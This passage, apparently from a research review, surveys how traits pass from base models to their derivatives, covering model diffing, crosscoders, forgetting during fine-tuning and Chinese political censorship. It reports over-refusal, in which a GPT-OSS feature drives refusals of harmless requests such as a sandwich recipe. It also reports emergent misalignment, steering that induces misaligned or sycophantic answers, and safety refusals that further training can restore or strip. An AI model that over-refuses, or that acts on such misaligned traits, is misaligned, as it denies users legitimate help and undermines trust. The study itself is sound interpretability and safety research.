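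If an operator builds an assistant and its reward model from the same checkpoint, these leanings could reach the assistant by two routes. The penalty in reinforcement learning would preserve the assistant's starting log-odds, and the reward would favour the same leanings. Christian and colleagues make this argument but didn't train an assistant to measure the combined effect.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tested chat models directly, on the balance between honesty and kindness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that the speaker privately rates between one and five stars. The model chooses what the speaker should say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The team fitted the choices to a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech:

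```
utility of a remark =  w_inf · (how well it conveys the true rating)
                     + w_soc · (how good a rating it suggests)
                     + w_pre · (how well it projects the intended balance
                                of honesty and kindness)
```

The formula measures the first part by the log probability that the listener infers the true rating, and the second by the number of stars the listener would expect. The speaker should choose remarks with higher utility more often.

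Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" has an 80% chance of inferring that rating and infers 1.2 stars on average. For "not amazing", the figures are 20% and 2.5 stars. Ignoring the third part, a speaker with weights of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness gets a utility of 0.20 from "terrible" and −0.38 from "not amazing", so the speaker should be blunt. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the utilities are 0.63 and 0.86, so the speaker should be tactful. Murthy and colleagues inferred a model's weights from its choices.

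One study trained two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each of two preference datasets with each of two algorithms, DPO and PPO, for eight runs in all. One dataset, UltraFeedback, rewards qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions, while the other, HH-RLHF, emphasizes harmlessness more. Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did under both datasets and both algorithms. UltraFeedback raised the weight on information and HH-RLHF raised the weight on kindness, but the two models did not converge.

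Murthy and colleagues made only one pass through the preference data, and most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. The gap between Christian and colleagues' reward models similarly narrowed early and then levelled off. This pattern suggests that training longer on the same data would not have removed the differences. It isn't conclusive, because training software often takes smaller steps as a run goes on, which also makes the early changes the largest.

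One value that did converge under PPO was the formula's number for the balance a speaker wants to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. It ended at about 0.7 in all four PPO runs, whereas under DPO it ended near 1 for Qwen and lower for Llama. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, and a very small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A shared reward should hide starting differences most under these conditions. ArmoRM, one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues studied, is built on Llama 3, so Qwen was trained with a reward model that has another model family's biases.

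### Whether the differences began in pretraining

Murthy and colleagues suggest that the base model and its pretraining data matter more than the preference data, but their experiment can't show this because both models had already been through their developers' assistant training. The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained have the same limitation, though the results are still useful to an operator choosing between two chat models.

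Christian and colleagues tested one pair of models that had only been pretrained, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by how likely each model was to give them as an answer when asked for the best or worst thing. Llama favoured agency for the best thing and Gemma favoured communion, and the pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it did in their chat versions. For this pair, at least, the leaning existed before assistant training. The team didn't run the test on pretrained Qwen, whose reward model had the most persistent leaning.

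A pretrained model may already have learned from an assistant. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Alibaba used earlier Qwen chat models to filter Qwen2.5's pretraining data and to write some of it. A tendency in the pretrained model could therefore have come from the post-training of those earlier chat models.

The same paper gives some evidence against pretraining as the source of bias. It finds that pretrained models almost never follow misleading cues, such as a user's suggested answer. For most of the biases tested, their internal activations also showed little sign of the bias beyond what question difficulty would explain. This doesn't contradict Itzhak and colleagues, whose pretrained models also scored near zero on the biases they used to choose their models. The checkpoint may determine how a model responds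 to tuning without containing a fully formed bias. If so, an operator could test a base model, find no bias, and still end up with a biased model after fine-tuning.

A one-word answer may also be a poor measure of a stable leaning. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models 4,442 questions such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They then posed each choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. An instruction-tuned Olmo 3 model answered "Monarch" every time to the direct question and in 93% of the situations. When asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of direct answers but only 13% of the situations. Across four models, about half of the questions had a dominant answer, and only a quarter of those answers persisted in the everyday situations.

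Christian and colleagues varied the wording of their 54 questions, but every question asked for the best or worst thing. The results show that the leaning isn't tied to one phrase, but they don't establish that a Llama-based model would favour independence over family when someone asks whether to take a job abroad.

Vo and colleagues also followed Olmo 3 through its training, using the developer's checkpoints from each stage. Preferences that survived a change of situation were already present for 9.8% of questions after pretraining, and for 12.6% after all post-training. Preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. In the instruction-tuned version, the most persistent answers matched the pretrained model's favourite answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the least persistent. This supports the pretraining view, though preferences such as a favourite butterfly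 are very different from moral values.

Further fine-tuning on varied answers removed 42% of the persistent preferences and 41% of those that depended on the wording, so the two kinds were about equally easy to train away. The team concluded that persistent preferences are harder to remove. Fine-tuning did reduce them by fewer percentage points (4.5, compared with 10.3), but they were much rarer to begin with. Changing only the system prompt did work less well on the persistent preferences, removing 15% of them and 23% of the others.

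### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would pretrain models with the same architecture, size, tokenizer and amount of text, and vary only the content of the text. It would need several models for each body of text, because pretraining runs on the same text can also differ by chance. Every model would then get the same assistant training, with several seeds and more than one dataset, including one aimed directly at the trait under study. The experimenter would measure the trait before and after each stage, in many situations, and keep training well past 100,000 preference pairs.

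Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different text but rejected it as too expensive. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, used a cheaper method. They made six copies of an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint taken 49 billion tokens into pretraining. They then continued pretraining each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or discussions of harmful requests. All six then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with three seeds.

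After supervised fine-tuning, the copy trained on web pages and the copy trained on safety text scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability. DPO then lowered the web copy's rate of refusing harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic, used instead of DPO, lowered the rates by 16.9 and 6.1 points. Neither kind of later training was about safety. The difference in pretraining appeared only in how much of the earlier refusal training each copy lost, so a developer who compared the two after supervised fine-tuning would have seen almost no difference.

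The advantage of the safety text shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller part of pretraining. It was 9.1 points for copies made after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. At 504 billion, the variation between seeds was already larger than the effect. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognize harmful requests.

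Unlike any of the crossed studies, this experiment holds architecture, size and tokenizer fixed. But the copies share 99% of their pretraining, while Llama and Gemma come from separate runs, so the experiment probably understates how far two unrelated base models can differ. Its main result also concerns refusals, so it doesn't show whether values such as agency and communion behave the same way.

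All this work is limited by model size, since the largest model that any of these teams trained for its main experiment has 11 billion parameters. The gap that Christian and colleagues measured between "Freedom" and "Love" generally widened with size among existing chat models, which suggests that large models could start further apart. No one has tested whether bringing them together would take more than 100,000 preference pairs.

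## What comparing the internals of a model and its derivative shows

Two models can score alike in behavioural tests and still differ internally. Lu and colleagues' copies of OLMo-2 scored alike until further training exposed the internal difference. Model diffing compares the internal activity or weights of two related models to look for such differences.

Much of this work bears on a dispute about whether post-training builds new internal mechanisms, such as one for refusing requests, or changes when and how strongly a network uses mechanisms it learned in pretraining. The persona selection model would lead one to expect the second. If post-training mostly reuses existing mechanisms, an operator can remove a habit from a model's replies without removing the mechanisms that produced it, and another operator may be able to bring the habit back with little effort. Less of a derivative's character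 depends on its base model if post-training mostly builds new mechanisms.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

For each token a language model reads, every layer passes on a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. A single number rarely means anything by itself, so researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to something recognisable, such as Python code or an apology. A model can represent many more features than there are numbers in the list, because only a few features are active on any one token.

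A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds features automatically. It learns a set of directions and is trained to rebuild each activation by adding together a few of them. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages on which it is most active. They can then test that interpretation by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and seeing how the replies change.

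A dictionary learned from the base model usually rebuilds the chat model's activations well, which it should not do if post-training had built a lot of new machinery. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, found that the base model's dictionaries disturbed the 9-billion-parameter chat model's predictions only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model itself. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same in Dream-7B, a model that writes by filling in masked text, at every layer tested except the deepest.

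*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using dictionaries of 65,536 features with 100 active per token. With the base dictionaries, switching from pretraining text to chat text raised the share of unexplained variation by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so the change of text had a larger effect than the change of model. The Qwen dictionaries lost almost no explanatory power, which the team attributes to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

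Wang and colleagues used the same kind of transfer to study emergent misalignment. They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining documents, and applied it to the post-trained versions. The "toxic persona" feature came from this dictionary, so the base model already had a direction for it before any fine-tuning on bad advice.

A good average score can miss a small but important change. *Gemma Scope* suggests that post-training mostly re-weights existing features but also adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. A refusal mechanism could be one of the new features, since it needs to act on only a few requests.

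Galichin and colleagues argue for a stronger form of reuse, which they call feature drift. They selected the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the base and chat models' activations differed most clearly, and measured the overlap between the two sets of active features:

```
overlap = features active in both models / features active in either model
```

Of all the features active in either model, the share active in both ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 features active in each model, that means about 18 to 67 were shared. The old dictionary still described the chat model's activations fairly well, but with different entries. Any disturbance of that size would switch some features on and off, so the overlap figures alone don't prove a systematic shift.

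Their case study of refusal is more informative. In Gemma 2 2B, they picked the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model, then picked 64 the same way in the base model. Only five features were in both sets. Adjusting the chat model's 64 changed how often it refused, while adjusting the base model's 64 had much less effect. They conclude that post-training put existing features to a new use. However, the best combination of the chat model's 64 features accounted for only about a quarter of the direction that controls refusal. The rest may be existing features that the dictionary missed, or something new.

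### How a crosscoder compares two models

A dictionary learned from the base model can only describe a chat model in terms the base model already had, so it is poorly suited to finding anything new. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) introduced a tool that learns one dictionary for both models.

A crosscoder works on paired activations. The researcher runs the same text through the base model and the chat model and records both models' activations at the same layer, *h_base* and *h_chat*, for each token. An encoder turns the pair into a single code, a list of strengths *f* in which most entries are zero. Two decoders then use that code to rebuild the two activations separately. Each feature *j* therefore has one strength but two directions, *d_base* and *d_chat*:

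```
rebuilt h_base = constant + sum over j of  f_j · d_base,j
rebuilt h_chat = constant + sum over j of  f_j · d_chat,j
```

In the original version, training minimises the errors in both reconstructions plus a penalty on the use of features. Vertical bars stand for the length of a vector, and λ sets the size of the penalty:

```
|h_base − rebuilt h_base|²  +  |h_chat − rebuilt h_chat|²
      +  λ · sum over j of  f_j · ( |d_base,j| + |d_chat,j| )
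```

After training, the lengths of a feature's two directions determine its label. If the feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to nothing. The usual score is

```
score_j = ½ · ( 1 + ( |d_chat,j| − |d_base,j| ) / (the larger of the two lengths) )
```

A feature with equal lengths in the two models scores 0.5. Researchers commonly label features between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, those below 0.1 as base-only and those above 0.9 as chat-only. A feature with a length of 4 in the chat model and 3 in the base model scores 0.625 and gets no label.

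Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model and most of the rest shared. Nearly all of the shared features pointed in almost the same direction in both models. A few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions, and the team suspects that Claude 3 Sonnet was using a concept from the base model in a new way.

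These results supported reuse, since about 99% of features were not specific to either model. But most of the model-specific features had no clear meaning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that such features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated subjects. They attributed this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces reconstruction error for both models, so a feature exclusive to one model has to be active more often to reduce the total error as much. They also repeatedly found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models, which is odd if post-training mainly adds features.

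### False chat-only features

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed two ways the crosscoder's sparsity penalty can produce features that look exclusive to the chat model but aren't.

The training penalty on decoder length can erase a feature from the base model's side when the concept is merely weaker there. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 10 to the chat model's activations and one of length 1.5 to the base model's, the feature's strength is 1, and the penalty weight λ is 4. For each model, training minimises (true length − decoder length)² + 4 × decoder length. The best decoder length is the true length minus 2, or zero if that would be negative. The decoder lengths are therefore 8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, and the feature scores 1, as though the base model lacked the concept.

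The penalty is also the same whether a shared concept is represented by one feature or split into two. One shared feature adds *f* · (|*d_base*| + |*d_chat*|) to the penalty. A base-only copy and a chat-only copy add *f* · |*d_base*| and *f* · |*d_chat*|, which sum to the same amount. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions. Such splitting may also help explain why Anthropic found equal numbers of exclusive features, because each split adds one exclusive feature to each model.

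To identify the false cases, the team calculated the multiple of each feature's chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model's. The base multiple divided by the chat multiple is near zero for a concept that only the chat model has, and near one for a concept equally present in both. The team calculated this ratio on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, to catch erased features, and again on the part it reconstructed, to catch split ones. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B failed this test.

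Instead of penalizing length, the corrected method keeps only the most active features in each batch of text, about 100 per token in this study. The crosscoder then faces no penalty for including a weak direction in the base model, while splitting a concept takes up two places among the kept features instead of one. This version labelled fewer features chat-only, but most of those passed the test. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has since used the corrected method for the same reason.

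The remaining features are easy to recognise as parts of an assistant's character. Several concern refusal, with separate features for requests for harmful instructions and for remarks based on stereotypes. Others respond when the user states something false, leaves out necessary information, makes a joke or asks for a reply of a certain length. One had an activation of 57 on the question "When were you scared?" and only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to track questions about the model itself.

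To test how much these features matter, Minder and colleagues put the base model's activations into the chat model, then added features to bring its predictions closer to the chat model's usual ones. Adding all of the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, but 59% over whole replies. Among the 3,176 features that scored highest on the chat-only measure, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap over those nine tokens, while adding the bottom half closed 6%.

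About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers between the user's turns and the model's. Using the chat model's activations on those markers and the base model's everywhere else did as well as adding the top half of the features. Much of the difference between the two models therefore lies in how a reply begins, which fits Chen, Perin and colleagues' finding that adapting a network's last step mostly changes openings and organisation. An operator may also overestimate how much has changed, because a model that opens every reply like an assistant may still draw on much the same material as before.

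The corrected crosscoder still can't settle the dispute. It gives each feature a single pattern of activity for both models, so when an old direction begins to respond to different text, the crosscoder may count it as a new feature. Minder and colleagues say they cannot distinguish such a direction from a new one. A base dictionary has the opposite weakness, because it can find only old features. Together, the studies show that most features survive post-training and that models use some of them differently afterwards, but it is still unknown how many features are new.

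Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, compare the models without using a dictionary. They feed a fine-tuned layer's input to the matching layer of the pretrained model and call the output the pretraining part. They subtract this from the fine-tuned layer's own output to get the fine-tuning part. When they made the fine-tuning part 25% larger throughout Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. They infer that such beliefs were common in the fine-tuning data. The experiment shows that post-training affected stated beliefs as well as format. It doesn't show whether post-training built anything new, because the subtraction would work equally well if post-training had only re-weighted existing components.

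### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning on a single subject leaves much clearer traces than chat training does. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 experimental models fine-tuned from seven starting models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, six played a game of hinting at a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats.

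The team ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text through each model and its original. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations, then converted that average into the words it most resembled. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Across the groups of models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject. When the team added the difference back at greater strength and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking produced a heading for a cake recipe.

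An AI agent built on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. With these readings and five questions to the models, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. Without the readings, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions. Releasing a narrowly trained derivative of a public model may therefore reveal what was in its training data to anyone who compares its weights with the original's.

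The team thinks the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example covers baking, the model can reduce its error by representing baking whatever the text is about. Removing the difference made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, but made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text.

Mixing varied, ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. Even one piece for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent no longer did well in any setting. However, the added text sometimes made models learn the false facts less thoroughly, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

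Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. The team could also still identify the narrow subject when it compared the finished model with the pretrained one, even though that comparison includes all of the developer's chat training. The team therefore doubts that narrowly trained test models are good stand-ins for ordinary derivatives. This doubt doesn't invalidate the behavioural evidence of emergent misalignment, but a mechanism found inside a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad advice may not exist in a product trained on varied data.

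Standard crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow training, because a change that affects little text contributes little to the total error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term that rewards rebuilding the difference between the two models. If *a* is the original model's activation and *b* the derivative's, the new term is

```
| (b − a)  −  sum over non-shared j of  f_j · ( d_derivative,j − d_original,j ) |²
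```

The team reserved a fifth of the dictionary for shared features and left those features out of the sum so that they could not absorb the change. The team also had each model read replies written by both models, which brings out differences that ordinary web text might not.

In all ten test models, the method found features connected to the training. One to three features were usually enough. An earlier type of crosscoder, which also set some features aside as shared, succeeded on six. When the new method compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its non-shared features scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so it didn't find false differences.

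Kassem and colleagues then steered the original models, which were already chat models, with the directions they had found. They found that the direction from a misaligned derivative made its original give misaligned answers too, and they take this as evidence that the original already had the capability but didn't normally use it. But steering also made an original model accept a false fact it had correctly rejected before, that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F. Researchers had made up that claim to test fine-tuning, so the original is unlikely to have already contained it. Steering may instead supply content that the later layers can interpret, in which case it can't show that the original already had a trait.

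### Comparing models from different families

Crosscoders can compare models that have no common ancestor. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained on outputs from its R1 model. They matched passages of text because the models use different tokenizers, and set aside 5% of the dictionary for features that could contribute to only one model.

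Before looking for differences, they tested whether the shared part of the dictionary meant the same thing in both models. They took a sycophancy direction derived from Llama without the crosscoder, translated it through the shared features, and added it to Qwen. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. Two unrelated pretraining runs had evidently produced compatible representations of this trait, which may be one reason different developers can train similar assistants.

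Some of the features that belonged to one model were political.

| Feature | Model | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen3-8B | Propaganda-like answers | A more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square, where the model normally refuses |
| American exceptionalism | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Strong claims of American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
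| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |
| Refusal on copyright grounds | GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal of harmless requests, including one for a sandwich recipe | Attempts at protected text, mostly invented |

Jiralerspong and Bricken also found narrower features in Qwen for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and accusations of Chinese "debt trap" diplomacy. To measure the effects of the two main political features, they steered each at several strengths on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the replies. Each feature changed its own model's answers and hardly affected the other's. When the prompts were about other countries, the steered models still brought up China or the United States, so the features don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

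As a further check, the researchers trained a direct translation between the two models' activations, without the crosscoder. None of the political features had a similar effect after translation. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, which varied the random seed and the space set aside for exclusive features. The American feature appeared in four runs, and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three. Most of the features assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers recommend the method only for initial screening.

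The feature in DeepSeek's version of Qwen is the most relevant to inheritance, because it resembles one in another model built on Qwen3. But it could have come from Alibaba's pretraining, DeepSeek's later training or both, and Jiralerspong and Bricken don't say which. Finding out would require a comparison that included the Qwen3-8B base model.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

A trait that disappears from a model's replies may still be present in its activations. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long it lasts there. They pretrained small models on an artificial language in which each symbol expands into two others, and so on down to the tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, which work like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the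 six.

The deleted expansions' share of the models' output soon fell from a half to almost nothing, but the models could still process them correctly in a prompt. When the team replaced a permitted expansion with a deleted synonym, the model's internal state hardly changed and it predicted the next token correctly. This ability broke down only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues think the two kinds of forgetting have different causes. The training data pushes steadily against producing the deleted expansions. Nothing in the data pushes for or against understanding them, so that ability wears away through random noise in the updates. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, each step has a size of roughly the learning rate η. Steady steps add up in proportion to their number *t*, while random ones partly cancel out:

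```
steady push:    distance ≈ η · t       so   t ≈ distance / η
random noise:   distance ≈ η · √t      so   t ≈ ( distance / η )²
```

Tripling the learning rate should therefore make suppression three times as fast and internal forgetting nine times as fast. Measurements at three learning rates fitted both predictions. In another run, the loss stopped pushing down the deleted expansions once they were rare enough. Internal forgetting continued at the same pace, as expected if noise is the cause. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights slowed the forgetting and could prevent it.

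The same pattern appeared in real languages. Luo and colleagues pretrained an eight-layer model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about that point. It recovered French immediately if the team reintroduced the language before this deterioration, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. English and Turkish, which have less structure in common, gave similar results. The team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to prefer certain code formatting, but found this delay between the change in output and the change in representations only in some cases.

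This suggests that an operator who trains a habit out of a model can't tell by testing for it whether the habit has been erased or suppressed. A better test is to retrain the model on a few examples of the habit. If it returns much faster than a model that never had it would learn it, the part of the model that produces it has probably survived. Huang and colleagues saw something like this with safety training, when models that had returned to their original safety scores relearned safe behaviour faster. A derivative's missing refusals may therefore be easy to restore, and a bias that its operator removed may return just as easily when a customer trains the model further.

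Long training may not be selective about what it erases. If random noise causes the erasure, it will wear down whatever the new data neither uses nor protects, including traits the operator wanted to keep. The learning rate would then have an effect that behavioural tests won't reveal. Halving it and training for twice as many steps gives about the same suppression but half as much progress towards internal forgetting.

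Heavily retrained products such as Composer 2 may have changed enough to erase some of what the base model learned, but nobody has measured this. Luo and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, and their findings about grammatical rules and languages may not apply to values or political positions. An opinion may depend on features that the model constantly uses for other purposes. Further training would then preserve those features, and the model could keep the ability to express the opinion for longer than it kept its French.

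### Shared features and different behaviour

Two models can share a feature and still behave differently. GPT-4o already had the toxic persona feature when it was a well-behaved assistant, before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning changed how active the feature was. Galichin and colleagues' comparison shows the same for refusal, since the chat model used features that were already in the base model's dictionary but had not responded to harmful requests in the same way.

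A missing feature is also unreliable evidence of what a model can't represent or learn to express. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama can understand the Communist Party's positions without having Qwen's particular direction for them. Llama might represent them through a combination of other features, and suitable training might still lead it to express them.

Dictionaries also leave out part of what a model does. In Minder and colleagues' test on whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild accounted for at least as much of the difference from the base model as the part it rebuilt. Most of these studies also looked at only one middle layer, but in Dream-7B the base model's dictionary stopped working at the deepest layer. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the features crosscoders find reflect real differences in how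 models process information.

Comparing internals is therefore most useful for suggesting what to test, as with the unexpected copyright feature in GPT-OSS. It can't replace testing how the models behave. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and Nous Research's Hermes 3 differ widely in what they refuse, yet a dictionary learned from the base model they share would probably fit both.

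## Political censorship in models built on Chinese open weights

Political censorship is the closest thing to a natural experiment on inheritance, because its source is easier to trace than that of most traits. Any developer might make an assistant polite or cautious, but a company in Tokyo has no obvious reason to train its model to defend the Chinese constitution. If a Japanese model built on Alibaba's Qwen does so, the behaviour almost certainly came from Alibaba. Political censorship also directly tests the claim by the two House committee chairmen that every product built on a Chinese model carries the original's behaviour.

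*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* defines censorship as content restrictions that a government requires and companies carry out. The study tested nine models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of the questions and the Western ones no more than 3%, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from the Slovak research institute CEIAS. A model can also censor by reciting an official position, and it can favour China in disputes that no rule mentions. These three behaviours may have different origins.

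### What Chinese rules ask of developers

China's rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public inside the country, and they cover both pretraining and post-training. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes the technical requirements that a national standards committee published in February 2024. A developer must reject a source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. It must also leave out anything that Chinese law blocks, including Wikipedia. The finished model must refuse at least 95% of one set of test questions and no more than 5% of another. A developer could hardly pass both tests without training the model on when to refuse.

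CEIAS adds that developers must keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. Unlike refusals trained into the weights, a filter built on that list would stay in the developer's service when the weights are released.

The rule on training text could affect a model even if nobody taught it to refuse. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use "censorship bias" for the effect of training on state-censored text. A model trained this way may be less likely to express views that censors routinely remove. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region influences its training text, choice of languages and moderation policies, so an outsider who tests only the finished model will struggle to separate their effects. One way to separate them is to compare a base model with its chat version.

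### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent's *It's the humans, not the data* compares the base and chat versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second's airspace and the second shoots it down. The model chooses which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. A model that favours one side should change its answer between the two questions. The team also swapped the order of the countries and their roles. The team wrote 79 accounts and based its results on the 31 where the answers usually changed as they should.

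The score is the log-odds of choosing China over the other country, so 0 means even odds and each additional point multiplies the odds in China's favour by about 2.7. The base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, or odds of 0.86 to 1 (about a 46% chance of choosing China). The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 (a 95% chance). The difference of 3.06 points means the odds rose by a factor of about 21. The paper's abstract gives the shift as 18-fold, but that figure is the chat version's odds rather than the change from the base version.

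| Model | Log-odds, base version | Log-odds, chat version | Odds of choosing China, base version | Odds of choosing China, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | 0.86 | 18.4 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | 0.78 | 1.19 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Post-training moved all three Western models away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04 points. Six of the seven models, all but Yi, thus moved in the direction expected from their developer's home country. Seven coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as six to one one time in eight, so the count alone could easily be chance. A test that also accounts for the size of each shift gives a statistically significant result (p = 0.032). Only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side, though, so the results are good evidence about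 Alibaba's post-training but weak evidence about Chinese developers in general.

Qwen's preference doesn't seem to rest on facts about China. When Bladon and Bent invented country names, the chat version favoured Zhaodong most and Bretherland least. Among real countries, it favoured China far more strongly over the United States (+4.34) than over Indonesia (+0.78). But the preference was much weaker in more natural answers. When Qwen wrote out its reasoning first, the score fell to +0.84, and it chose China and the other country almost equally often.

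The base version scored near neutral even though Alibaba had used earlier Qwen chat models to filter and write some of its pretraining data. It may still have a leaning. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may not reveal a preference in a base model, in which case post-training would have made an existing preference visible. Itzhak and colleagues' work on cognitive biases raised the same possibility. A further complication is that GLM's base version behaved very differently from the other six, which suggests that Zhipu may have included instruction data in its pretraining.

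The study also can't show which part of post-training caused the shift, or whether Alibaba intended it. Training a model to refuse certain questions about China might make it favour China in unrelated disputes as a side effect. The accounts also exclude, by design, Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where the rules are strictest and where an operator would most expect censorship.

Developers who work under the same rules get quite different results on politically sensitive subjects. CEIAS asked four newer Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, and used Claude to judge whether China's official positions had displaced the answer. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most sensitive topics, Claude found such displacement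 in 41% of Kimi's English answers, 35% of DeepSeek V3.2's, about 14% of Qwen 3.5's and 8% of GLM-5's.

Qwen was one of the least affected models in this test, although it had shown the strongest leaning in Bladon and Bent's test. The Qwen versions tested differ greatly in size and age, and the two tests measure different things. When CEIAS asked about Taiwan itself, Qwen gave a censored answer 97.5% of the time, even to questions about food. An operator can't assume that a model family that does well on one kind of political question will do well on another.

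CEIAS accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies. Some hosts may add their own instructions, so the results don't show how much of the behaviour comes from the weights. The difference matters to anyone building on Kimi K2.5, as Cursor did.

### State media in the training text

The strongest evidence for pretraining as a cause comes from models that no Chinese regulator supervises. For their 2026 *Nature* paper, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text used to train language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Developers outside China who train on ordinary web pages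 will therefore include this material without seeking it out.

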